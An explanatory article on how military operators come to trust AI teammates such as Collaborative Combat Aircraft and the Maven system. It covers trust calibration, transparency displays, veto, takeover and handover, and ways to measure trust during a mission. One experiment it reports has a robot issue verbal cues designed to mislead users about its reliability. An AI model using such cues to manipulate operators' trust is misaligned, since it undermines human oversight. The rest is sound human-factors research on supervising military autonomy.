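# Human trust in autonomous AI teammates in military command, and when loss of trust should lead to human takeover

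## What does it mean for a commander to trust an AI teammate?

Armed forces have begun to give AI systems jobs that people used to do, such as flying beside a crewed fighter, proposing targets or drafting courses of action for a headquarters. The officers who direct these systems have to decide how closely to supervise them. Psychologists and engineers study that decision as a matter of trust, and their findings inform whether a human should take back control from an AI system when a commander's trust in it falls.

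A US Air Force test in October 2026 is a simple example of the problem. The pilot of a crewed F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet made by Anduril, while both aircraft were in flight, but did not control its every movement. According to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, the pilot gave high-level directives, which software on board the YFQ-44A interpreted and turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres the YFQ-44A flew or any details of the software that flew them, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

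Suppose that on some later flight the pilot tells the YFQ-44A to cover an area to the north, and it swings wide to the west first. It may have detected a radar that the pilot cannot see, or it may have made a mistake. The pilot has only a few seconds to leave it alone or call it back, which is too little time to check its reasons. Ordinary talk of "trusting the machine" does not distinguish between what the pilot believes about the aircraft, how good the aircraft actually is at this job, and what the pilot then does, even though these may not match.

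### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The standard definition of trust comes from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of research on trust in automation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, adopts their definition of trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve their goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The pilot would not need to trust the YFQ-44A if its every turn were predictable, or if a wrong turn could not hurt anyone or spoil anything. A pilot's ease with the aircraft during simulated combat therefore shows little about how the same pilot will feel when the missiles are real.

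*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines trust more narrowly, as confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its tasks. Lee and See's definition is broader because it includes the person's goals. An aircraft might fly superbly toward an objective its commander does not want. Conversely, the National Academies committee warns that people may distrust an AI system that performs well, because it acts on more information than they have and its choices look wrong to them. The swing to the west could be an example of this.

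Trustworthiness is how well the AI system performs and keeps within its authority, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Konaev and colleagues found that US defence researchers tend to talk of building "trust into the system" through features such as reliability and explainability. Strictly speaking, engineers can build in trustworthiness, but trust has to form in a person, who may distrust an excellent machine or quickly come to trust a poor one. In a 2017 report cited in the same brief, the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research institute, wrote that "trust is not an innate trait of the system".

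Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the AI's advice or leaving it in control. In Lee and See's account, trust is only one of its causes. Trust combines with self-confidence and other attitudes to form an intention, and workload and task demands then help determine whether the person acts on it. So a pilot with two enemy aircraft closing may leave the YFQ-44A to itself while trusting it very little, because the pilot has no attention to spare. Another pilot may think highly of it but still give it detailed orders because they are more confident in their own judgement. The National Academies committee complains that many studies define or measure trust as reliance. Anyone asking whether falling trust should return control to a human needs to keep the two separate, because a return of control is itself a change in reliance and may have causes other than trust.

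A commander's position is in one respect harder than a pilot's, because the pilot watches the aircraft, while a commander at a headquarters often sees only what a staff officer passes on after deciding whether to believe the software. The committee notes that trust in a technology affects these indirect users as well as the people at the controls, and that it spreads between them through reputation and gossip, while much of the theory still models one human and one machine.

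### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the AI is for the task and conditions at hand. Overtrust is more trust than the AI warrants, and undertrust is less. The definition includes conditions because an AI may be trustworthy at a task in some conditions but not in others.

Suppose an AI system identifies vehicles in drone video. It is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in smoke. Over a month it makes 100 identifications in each condition, so its overall accuracy is 77.5%. An operator who has seen only that figure, and expects it to hold in any weather, will underestimate the system's accuracy by 17.5 percentage points in clear weather (undertrust) and overestimate it by the same amount in smoke (overtrust).

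How many correct identifications this loses depends on how accurate she is without the system. Suppose she is right 85% of the time in clear weather and 75% in smoke when she works from the raw video. The table gives the number of correct identifications under four rules she might follow. In the third row, she accepts eight in ten of the system's identifications regardless of the weather, picks the correct ones no better than chance, and makes the rest herself.

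| Operator's rule | Right in clear weather (of 100) | Right in smoke (of 100) | Total (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 95 | 60 | 155 |
| Accept nothing and judge alone | 85 | 75 | 160 |
| Accept eight in ten in both conditions | 93 | 63 | 156 |
| Accept in clear weather, judge alone in smoke | 95 | 75 | 170 |

Accepting everything costs her 15 correct identifications against the best rule, all of them in smoke. That is the price of overtrust. Accepting nothing costs her ten, all in clear weather, and that is the price of undertrust. The third rule looks like a prudent compromise and does barely better than blind acceptance, because equal reliance in unequal conditions makes both mistakes at once. (The table also counts every error alike. If a wrong identification in smoke could lead to a strike on an ambulance, the first rule is far worse than its total suggests.)

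Drawing on work by Erin Chiou and John Lee, the National Academies committee points out, however, that calibrated trust does not by itself produce good joint performance, and that it makes no difference when human and machine do well and badly in the same situations. If smoke impaired the operator in the example as much as the software, she too would score 95% and 60%, and every rule in the table would yield 155. Knowing precisely how poor the system is in smoke would not help her, because her own judgement would be no better. Another sensor or a decision to wait would help.

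Chiou and Lee also describe cases in which a person should rely on an AI system that does the task worse than the person would. If the operator would have to look away from an air-defence display to judge the smoky video herself, the 15 extra correct identifications may not be worth it. Good reliance depends on what else needs doing, because a commander who takes a task back from a weak system has less attention for other tasks.

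### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe human control by the person's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine prepares an action but carries it out only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a person supervises and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can step in before the action is complete.

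The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" fit functions better than whole machines, since all three can apply to one aircraft. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", so a human is in the loop for weapon release. The F-22 pilot is at most on the loop when the YFQ-44A chooses its route, and nobody is in the loop for the small control movements that hold the aircraft steady. General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes, said of the same test that such aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". A human therefore decides to shoot and sets the bounds, and the aircraft does the rest. Whatever law and policy require, the pilot's actual control depends on how wide those bounds are,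 how long the sequence runs and whether the pilot can still stop it.

A person in the loop can also do little without situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The pilot who sees the YFQ-44A turn west has perceived what is happening. Understanding it would mean knowing that the aircraft is avoiding a radar, and anticipating what comes next would mean foreseeing that it will reach the northern area two minutes late. Someone on the loop who only perceives what the aircraft is doing has the authority to step in but no good way to tell when to do so.

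Stepping in can itself mean several quite different acts:

- In a veto, the human blocks one action, such as a proposed shot, and the AI system keeps its role.
- In a shutdown, the human ends the system's operation, and perhaps nobody picks up the task. For a program that summarises reports this may be harmless. An aircraft in flight needs a fallback state, a safe condition such as circling at a set point, which it enters if no human takes control in time.
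- In a takeover, the human assumes control and does the task, whether or not the AI system asked for it.
- A handover is the organised process by which control passes from the AI to the human, together with the information the human needs to use it. A takeover without a proper handover leaves a person in charge who may not know what is going on.

Much of the time a commander will want none of these. The National Academies committee emphasises directability, the capacity of team members to influence one another's behaviour. If the second aircraft made an unwelcome turn, the F-22 pilot would ordinarily give it a new directive. Flying it directly would mean controlling two jets at once.

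### Teammate or tool?

The National Academies committee distinguishes a team from a person using a tool by the degree of control. Team members have considerable autonomy, no member has complete control over the others, and coordination emerges from their interactions. In that sense, an AI teammate is a system that has its own role in a team and performs it without step-by-step commands. The YFQ-44A under the F-22's direction fits this definition, at least during a test flight.

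Konaev and colleagues apply a higher standard. In 2021 they judged that intelligent systems were "still largely tools and not true teammates". They wrote that the US Defense Department hoped to build machines that adapt to the state of the people they work with, anticipate those people's intentions, and apply what they have learned to new situations. Military aircraft have advanced considerably since then, but turning a directive into manoeuvres still falls well short of anticipating what the pilot intends. Because the software's details are undisclosed, outsiders have little basis for crediting it with more.

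Some researchers reject the word "teammate" however capable the machine becomes. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has long argued that computers are not legally or morally responsible participants, and that people who picture them as teammates lose sight of who answers for the result. The argument has force in a military setting, where a human wingman who shoots down the wrong aircraft faces an inquiry and perhaps a court martial. He and the people who fly with him know this, and it is part of why they trust him. Nothing comparable holds for software. The Defense Department's ethical principles, as Konaev and colleagues report them, make humans responsible for the development, use and outcomes of AI systems in and out of combat. If none of that responsibility can pass to the machine, calling it a teammate will do harm after a disaster by suggesting that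 the machine can take some of the blame.

The committee observes that when a person makes a sacrifice to help a teammate, he passes a "strain test" and trust between them grows. An uncrewed aircraft that flies ahead into missile range has nothing to sacrifice. Planners liked Skyborg, an earlier Air Force programme for uncrewed partners to fighters, partly because they could tolerate losing some of the aircraft. A pilot may well feel grateful to a machine that "took the hit", but would learn nothing from the episode about what it will do next time.

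A decent reply to all this is that "teammate" can describe how work is divided without implying anything about moral standing. Soldiers have long worked in teams with dogs, and the committee mentions human-animal teams as an example of partners that share neither a mental model nor a way of communicating. People hold the handler, not the dog, responsible for a bite. The reply succeeds if a particular human is clearly responsible for what the system does, but otherwise Shneiderman's objection stands.

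### What was in service or on trial in late 2026

The YFQ-44A is one of two types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, the Air Force's name for uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. The other is the YFQ-42A, made by General Atomics. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 within a planned fleet of 1,000, and it has asked for $996.5 million to buy them in fiscal year 2027. Testing moved quickly in the second half of 2026:

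- In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.
- In November CCAs flew for the first time in a formation of several aircraft, as Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported. They practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, using Hivemind, autonomy software from the company Shield AI.
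- At the end of November Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, reported that the second type had also fired an AIM-120, from an internal weapons bay, and that both types were on order for production.

Both of these aircraft types were due to join another exercise, Emerald Flag, in December, according to *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026). The public record to that point consists of tests and exercises, so production orders do not mean the aircraft are operational teammates.

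The Maven Smart System is in daily use. It is a government-owned platform, developed by Palantir, that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. US officials credit it with a large part in the bombing of Iran. A Pentagon official put its users at more than 100,000, according to a September report (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including reserves, under an agreement of 1 October. About 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). For most of these people, Maven is simply a tool that answers their questions.

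AI agents built on top of it come closer to holding a role. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, built about 33 applications in the first two weeks of the Iran operation, according to its chief data and AI officer. One summarised incoming State Department cables. Another summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, which had taken staff four to five hours. The team ran its agents with a Palantir product also called Hivemind, which has no evident connection to Shield AI's. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* takes these figures from an interview in the trade outlet DefenseScoop and reports finding no independent confirmation of the number of applications. Although the figures are uncertain, the daily summary shows how an AI system can affect command without deciding anything, since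 the commander may never learn what it leaves out.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would build and provide autonomous and robotic capabilities across the US military, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes its stated purpose as dealing with a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with the technology. The command does not exist yet. *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026), published by the advocacy site Antiwar.com, gives a target date of October 2027 and notes that Congress must first approve it.

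## How do operators come to trust an AI teammate, and what keeps that trust accurate?

A pilot who directs a YFQ-44A for the first time already has an opinion of it, shaped by a briefing, other pilots' comments, and perhaps her dislike of the last piece of automation the Air Force gave her. Researchers have two standard accounts of how a person moves from this initial opinion to a settled level of trust. One describes what the person knows about the machine, and the other where the person's trust comes from.

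### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* divides the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

Suppose the pilot has given the aircraft 20 directives in training and it has carried out 18 of them as she wanted, which is performance information. An engineer then tells her that the route software keeps the aircraft well clear of any radar it detects. This is process information, and it might explain the other two cases. She also knows that the Air Force wants uncrewed aircraft to take risks so that crewed fighters don't have to, which is information about the aircraft's purpose. If the aircraft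 now swings west on its way north, she can work out a plausible reason.

People infer each kind of information from the others, and trust suffers when those inferences clash with what they see. Lee and See conclude that trust tends to hold up when it has several bases and can be fragile when it has only one. A pilot who knew only the "18 out of 20" success record could hardly see the swing west as anything but a possible third failure.

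When Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray studied operators' trust in machines, faith mattered early and predictability late. Muir had predicted the opposite order, which research on romantic couples has found. Operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of trust in its purpose. New users of a military system are in a similar position, since they are usually briefed on it before they use it.

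Besides weighing evidence, operators judge a machine by the category it seems to belong to and by what colleagues say about it. They also have feelings about it, which according to Lee and See influence reasoning more than reasoning influences them. In one experiment they describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred cancelled the effect.

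Lee and See add two requirements to calibration, resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution if large differences in a machine's capability produce large differences in trust. It has good specificity if it reflects the capability of each function (functional specificity) and changes as that capability changes over time (temporal specificity). The operator who knew only the average accuracy of her vehicle-identification system had trust with no temporal specificity, so she didn't adjust it when smoke made the system less accurate.

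### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

The second account divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, which varies with personality and culture. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the difficulty of the task and the person's workload, mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the person learns from others before first using the machine and from how the machine behaves during use.

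The same pilot's general liking for automation is dispositional trust. If she trusts the aircraft less on a night with bad weather and live missiles, the change is situational. Trust based on what she heard in the squadron and saw over 20 directives is learned. Performance, process and purpose mostly describe learned trust. The other two layers help explain why two pilots with identical briefings and flights may still trust the aircraft to different degrees.

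People who are strongly disposed to trust automation can still be good at noticing its failures. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest, as something to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do. They also caution that results from one culture may not carry over to another, which is a difficulty for alliances that want to share systems and training.

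### Which factors matter most

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, combined earlier studies to compare how much the robot, the person and the environment affect trust. Ten papers reported correlations (r), and 11 reported differences between experimental groups (d, measured in standard deviations). By the usual convention, an r of 0.25 or a d of 0.5 is a medium effect, and an r of 0.40 or a d of 0.8 is a large one.

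| Factor | Average r (number of studies) | Average d (number of studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, all factors | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot performance, such as reliability | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot attributes, such as personality and humanlike form | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment, such as task and team | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Human characteristics | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

The robot's performance had the strongest association with trust in both sets of studies. But an r of 0.34 means that performance accounted for only about 12% of the variation in trust, and the correlations differed between studies far more than chance would explain. The low figures for human characteristics are weak evidence that these characteristics do not matter. Hancock and colleagues attribute the low figures to a shortage of data, and the experimental figure comes from just two studies, one that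 found no effect (0.01) and one that found a large negative effect (−0.88).

The analysis is also of limited use to a commander because it left out studies of decision aids, which are closer to Maven than mobile robots are. Another limit is that nearly all the studies measured trust with a single questionnaire after the interaction, so the analysis shows what raises people's ratings but not what makes them accurate. People ought to respond to performance, so it is encouraging that they do. The 0.47 for attributes is less encouraging, because a robot's personality or humanlike shape usually has little bearing on whether it will do the job.

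Hancock and colleagues mention two military cases that fit the emphasis on performance. A bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work. The armed SWORD robot, which the US military sent to Iraq in 2007, had made unexpected movements because of technical faults, and soldiers never used it in the field.

A later analysis, *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction*, examined whether the kind of risk people face affects their trust. It recommends that researchers focus on improving robots' performance where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin because the statistical model relating the kinds of vulnerability to one another was not significant.

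### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service in 2014, let researchers study how trust develops over years of service, which a questionnaire after one session cannot show. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash and the pilot has not reacted by the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. It is meant to save pilots who have blacked out, lost their sense of which way is up or become fixated on a target, so it takes control when the pilot is least able to judge whether it should.

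Researchers interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year of service and found that most accepted and trusted it. Reliable performance raised their trust, especially when the system had saved a pilot's life. Few pilots experience such a rescue themselves, so they learned of rescues mostly from stories and, from 2016, from a cockpit recording of the system recovering an unconscious student's jet. Faults and unwanted activations could lower trust, although some pilots blamed faults on the hardware and still trusted the system. Many kept what the researchers considered a healthy scepticism.

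The designers had expected unwanted activations to be a problem. They ranked "do not impede the pilot" above "avoid collisions", so the system waits until very late to act. Pilots can also see a warning symbol as an automatic recovery approaches. The interviews raised the possibility that this symbol could change how pilots flew, which suggests that information meant to make a system predictable can also alter the behaviour the system was designed around.

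The ground collision system has one narrow job, and nearly everyone agrees on when it has done that job well. Pilots working with a YFQ-44A may take longer to form an accurate opinion of it, because it has many jobs and its success is harder to judge. The interviews show that F-16 pilots' trust in the collision system rose and fell for good reasons, but they cannot establish whether that trust matched the system's true reliability.

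### Higher trust and better-calibrated trust

Many experiments on transparency and explanation report that a new display raised trust, but that result alone does not show whether the display helped. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 60 are right. An operator with no display accepts six in ten of both the right and the wrong ones. She therefore accepts 36 right and 24 wrong, and makes 52 correct decisions (36 acceptances and 16 rejections). With display A, she accepts eight in ten of both kinds. Her reliance rises by a third, but her correct decisions rise only to 56. With display B, she accepts 54 of the right recommendations and six of the wrong ones. She still accepts 60 in total, but makes 88 correct decisions.

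Display A might score higher on a questionnaire about overall trust. To detect an advantage of display B, an experimenter has to include cases in which the AI is wrong and count misuse (relying on the AI when it is wrong) separately from disuse (rejecting it when it is right).

### Showing plans, reasons and predictions

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory tested their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which divides what an AI system should show its operator into three levels (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017, *Humans and Autonomy*). Level 1 is what the system is doing and plans to do, level 2 is its reasoning, and level 3 is the outcome it predicts. The levels deliberately follow the three parts of situation awareness.

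In the main experiment, run by Mercado and colleagues, participants planned the defence of a coastal base with uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles. In each of 24 scenarios, an AI planner offered two plans and recommended one. Other information supported the recommended plan in 63% of scenarios and the alternative in the rest, so a participant who always agreed with the planner would have been wrong 37% of the time. Each participant did eight scenarios with level 1 alone, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three.

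Both misuse and disuse fell when the planner showed its reasoning, with or without predictions, which is good evidence that participants' reliance was better calibrated. Trust ratings also rose, but only when participants saw all three levels. The extra information did not slow participants down or raise their workload, although transparency did raise workload in a 2026 experiment with Army aviators.

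Level 3 in that experiment included information about the planner's uncertainty, so a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues tested uncertainty separately from the rest of Level 3. Showing uncertainty improved participants' decisions, most clearly by helping them reject the planner's recommendation when the alternative was better. Their trust ratings did not rise significantly, so the ratings alone would not have shown this benefit.

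Experiments with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad showed less benefit. Showing the robot's reasoning raised trust above the level 1 condition, and in a later test showing its predictions improved both trust and situation awareness. Displaying uncertainty added no benefit in either test. Barnes and colleagues say they do not yet know in which settings, or in what form, uncertainty helps. In a simulated convoy, a short written reason for each suggested route change reduced misuse, but superfluous detail made performance worse.

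### Accuracy and confidence figures

A simpler remedy is to tell operators how accurate the machine is. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment, funded by the US Air Force, in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. The students could check each label against a photograph or accept it without looking. All four drones were always right for half the students, while one drone was right only 70% of the time for the rest. Half of each group knew every drone's accuracy in advance and learned after each response whether it had been correct.

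Students without this information gave all four drones similar ratings even when one was unreliable. Researchers call this system-wide trust, and it can let one poor machine lower people's trust in the good ones beside it. Students with the information rated the unreliable drone lower than the others, which shows better calibration, specifically better functional specificity. But their decisions were hardly better. Shaw gave the accuracy figures and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

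Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) point out another weakness of accuracy figures in their survey of the field, *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*. An operator who knows that a system is right 99% of the time still does not know whether it is right in the case in front of her. The survey lists seven kinds of information that could help her decide, which the examples below apply to a vehicle in drone video.

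| Kind of information | Example |
|---|---|
| Similar cases | The closest images in the training data, with the correct answers |
| Sensitivity | It would have been labelled a truck if the hull were a metre shorter |
| Influence | The shape of the turret counted most |
| Confidence or risk | 90% likely to be a tank |
| Past performance | Right in eight of ten cases like this one |
| Uncertainty | This image is unlike anything in the training data |
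| Logic | A tank, because it has tracks and a turret |

Researchers use "confidence" for different rows of this table, so their experiments can seem to contradict or support one another. Cancro and colleagues describe two studies of confidence displays, one showing past performance and the other showing how closely the current case matched the training data. The difference matters when, for example, a system trained in clear weather reports 90% confidence on a smoky image. The operator should ignore that number if the system also reports that the image is unlike anything in its training data.

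### Language-model teammates

Language models can produce a confidence figure and a fluent explanation for almost any answer, so it matters whether either one helps. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents over 24 matches. The evidence is civilian and comes from a game, and newer models have overtaken those the agents used, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the players were experts under time pressure with something to lose, a combination that most laboratory studies lack.

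The tournaments included two kinds of reliance. On some questions, an AI agent could answer for the team without asking, unless the humans had muted it. On others, the humans answered first, then saw two agents' answers with confidence figures and explanations before deciding.

Teams with AI did better than humans or AI alone. When humans made the final decision, they missed 3.9% of opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and misleading suggestions led them astray in 1.7%. Both rates are low, but the rate of missed opportunities rose to 64.5% when one of the two agents agreed with the team's wrong answer. A commander who consults two AI agents could easily make the same mistake by treating one agent's agreement as confirmation.

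When players and the AI disagreed, which was when players most needed the model's confidence figures, they would have picked the correct answer about as often by chance as by following those figures. Explanations helped more, and those that cited specific clues in the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. However, players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question on the surface, although coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether the AI was right.

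Muting an AI agent is a simple way to withdraw its authority to act, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active throughout. But in hindsight, only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early decisions were further off than the late ones, by almost ten questions on average in a round of 20. Gor and colleagues recommend better-calibrated confidence and explanations that point to evidence.

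### Cues that warn of overtrust and undertrust

An AI system could intervene when the operator's trust looks wrong, instead of displaying the same information all the time. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) calls such an intervention a trust calibration cue. The cue should lower the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success if that estimate is too high, and raise it if it is too low.

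They tested such cues in an online search-and-rescue game of ten rounds. At the end of each round, participants decided whether to accept a robot's finds without seeing them first. In one version, the robot's finds earned points in every round, but after the third round it began warning that it would misidentify targets. The number of participants who accepted its finds fell from 23 to 13 after the first warning. In another version, the robot's finds cost points in every round, and it began apologising and promising to improve. The number who accepted them rose from 10 to 18.

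The cues lowered trust in a good robot and raised it in a bad one, because the experimenters had designed them to test whether words could outweigh performance. The groups were small, the results were preliminary, and participants learned to ignore the cues within two rounds. Still, the experiment shows that a wrong cue can make trust less accurate. To issue a correct cue, a system needs accurate estimates of its own chance of success and of what the operator believes that chance to be, and the operator's belief is hard to observe. Perkins and colleagues add that frustration can look like distrust, in which case a cue meant to restore trust would address the wrong problem.

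In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee (not the John Lee of the 2004 review) doubt that better information will be enough in the long run. In complicated work people never have all the information, and too much of it can tire them so much that they hand decisions to the machine. Chiou and Lee propose that designers also aim for responsivity, the ability to anticipate what a person needs and respond usefully in varied situations. A responsive aircraft might hold back a routine report while its pilot is evading a missile. The proposal is plausible but unproven, as they were still developing a way to measure responsivity when they wrote.

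### Training on failures

Operators can also learn a machine's limits before they depend on it. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark et al., 2017) recommends that the military combine transparency with training in varied scenarios, including difficult ones, so that operators see how a system behaves when conditions change. In driving research, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) suggests that designers judge the information in tutorials and user guides by whether it gives drivers calibrated trust.

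Telling people about failures does not have the same effect as letting them practise. In a 2003 set of experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, cited by Lyons and colleagues, people who learned why a decision aid might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. Apparently, explaining why an aid fails can lead people to excuse its failures.

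Practice with prompt feedback looks more promising. Over the trivia tournaments, teams' error rate on questions they discussed with their AI agents fell from 28% to 18%, although without a comparison group it is hard to say how much of the drop came from players getting better at judging the AI. The players also learned the right answer almost immediately. A commander who reads a daily AI summary may get no such feedback, and so may use the system for years without learning when to doubt it.

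## Can an operator's trust be measured during a mission?

To detect that the pilot had stopped trusting the YFQ-44A, software in the F-22 would have to measure her trust within seconds of the unwelcome turn. The measurement would have to be accurate for her individually and not distract her from flying. A questionnaire after the flight, the usual measure in trust experiments, would come too late.

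*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) divides the existing measures into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. Engineers have also built mathematical models that estimate trust from events such as a machine's failures.

### Asking the operator

A widely used trust questionnaire, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, has 12 items. Five express distrust, so researchers reverse those scores before averaging all 12. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision* used a scale of this kind to compare versions of a decision aid in an experiment on hazardous flying weather. Average trust was 4.02 with the baseline version, 4.57 with a moderately accurate one, and 4.58 with a highly accurate one. Either participants did not trust the highly accurate version more than the moderately accurate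 one, or the scale was too coarse to show a difference. Another 27 participants gave no ratings because they missed the link to the form at the end.

Researchers have validated such scales mostly on civilians or on young service members with little field experience. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues therefore wrote a questionnaire on soldiers' trust in US Army weapons that use AI, chiefly armed drones and four-legged robots (*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). Soldiers compare the machine with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and not shooting friendly troops. The team collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top wargame to live firing.

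They then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers rise and fall together. Three of the resulting groups of questions made sense, covering whether the device works and follows the mission plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust that ran in the wrong direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and suspected that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. Timing is also a problem. After one live-fire exercise, which ended when all three drones had broken, a form could record what soldiers thought of this but not when they stopped trusting the drones.

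Operators can report their trust more quickly by pressing a button. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) asked people supervising a simulated drone to report every five to ten seconds whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Several found it hard not to press "gained" or "lost" hastily, and remembered pressing the wrong button by accident. Xu acknowledges that regular reporting adds to the mental strain of supervising. A pilot in combat would have even less attention to spare for it.

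### Watching what the operator does

Software can log an operator's behaviour without interrupting her. People who trust a system tend to follow its advice, check it less and hand it more decisions, according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. But these behaviours are only loosely related to trust. In an alarm-system experiment, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants who reported more trust during training later relied more on the system's all-clear signals. The correlation was only 0.31, so trust accounted for about 10% of the differences in how much people relied on those signals. Trust had no significant correlation with whether they acted on the alarms.

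*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes other experiments in which people's trust ratings did not match their behaviour, which one group of researchers called the "trust reliance paradox". *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* is more encouraging for military use. It reports that ratings and behaviour are generally positively correlated, and that the correlation strengthens as combat autonomy becomes more complex and the situation less familiar.

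Checking may be a better early sign of falling trust than acceptance, because an operator can start checking while she is still making up her mind. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of automated parking in which drivers spent more time watching a system they trusted less. One faulty drone can lower people's trust in the reliable ones beside it, and in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, de Visser, Momen and colleagues found that people supervising such a group also check the reliable drones more often. A rise in checking therefore does not show which drone has failed.

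Sometimes the pilot does nothing that could indicate trust. If the YFQ-44A flies a 20-minute transit that calls for no decisions, the pilot has nothing to accept or reject. Overrides can indicate lost trust, but they are a late warning because a pilot who overrides the aircraft has already begun to take control.

### When reliance changes and trust does not

The main difficulty with behavioural measures is that trust is only one cause of reliance. Suppose the F-22 pilot overrides the YFQ-44A twice on Monday and six times on Tuesday. She may trust it less, her commander may have ordered tighter control for Tuesday's flight, or she may have kept a habit from the previous week's exercises, which required her to direct every turn. On Wednesday a heavy workload may keep her from overriding it at all, regardless of how much she trusts it.

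Harder tasks can increase people's reliance on automation while reducing their trust in it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that people who find a task difficult may depend more on automation, even when they could do better alone. But seeing the automation make errors on the same task may lower their trust in it.

In a hypothetical series of flights divided into 1,000 short intervals, a pilot's trust in the aircraft is low in 100 intervals, and she overrides it in 60 of them. In the other 900 intervals, she overrides it 135 times because of orders, habit or a change of plan. Only 60 of the 195 logged overrides (31%) therefore coincide with low trust, and the log misses the 40 intervals in which her trust is low but she leaves the aircraft alone. If the software could use a record of orders and plan changes to exclude 90 of the 135 misleading overrides, the proportion would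 rise to 57%.

Trust can also change without a change in behaviour. Xu's participants went through the same scenarios twice. Their trust ratings differed significantly between the two rounds, but the rate at which they took control did not, so a log of their interventions would not have shown the change in trust.

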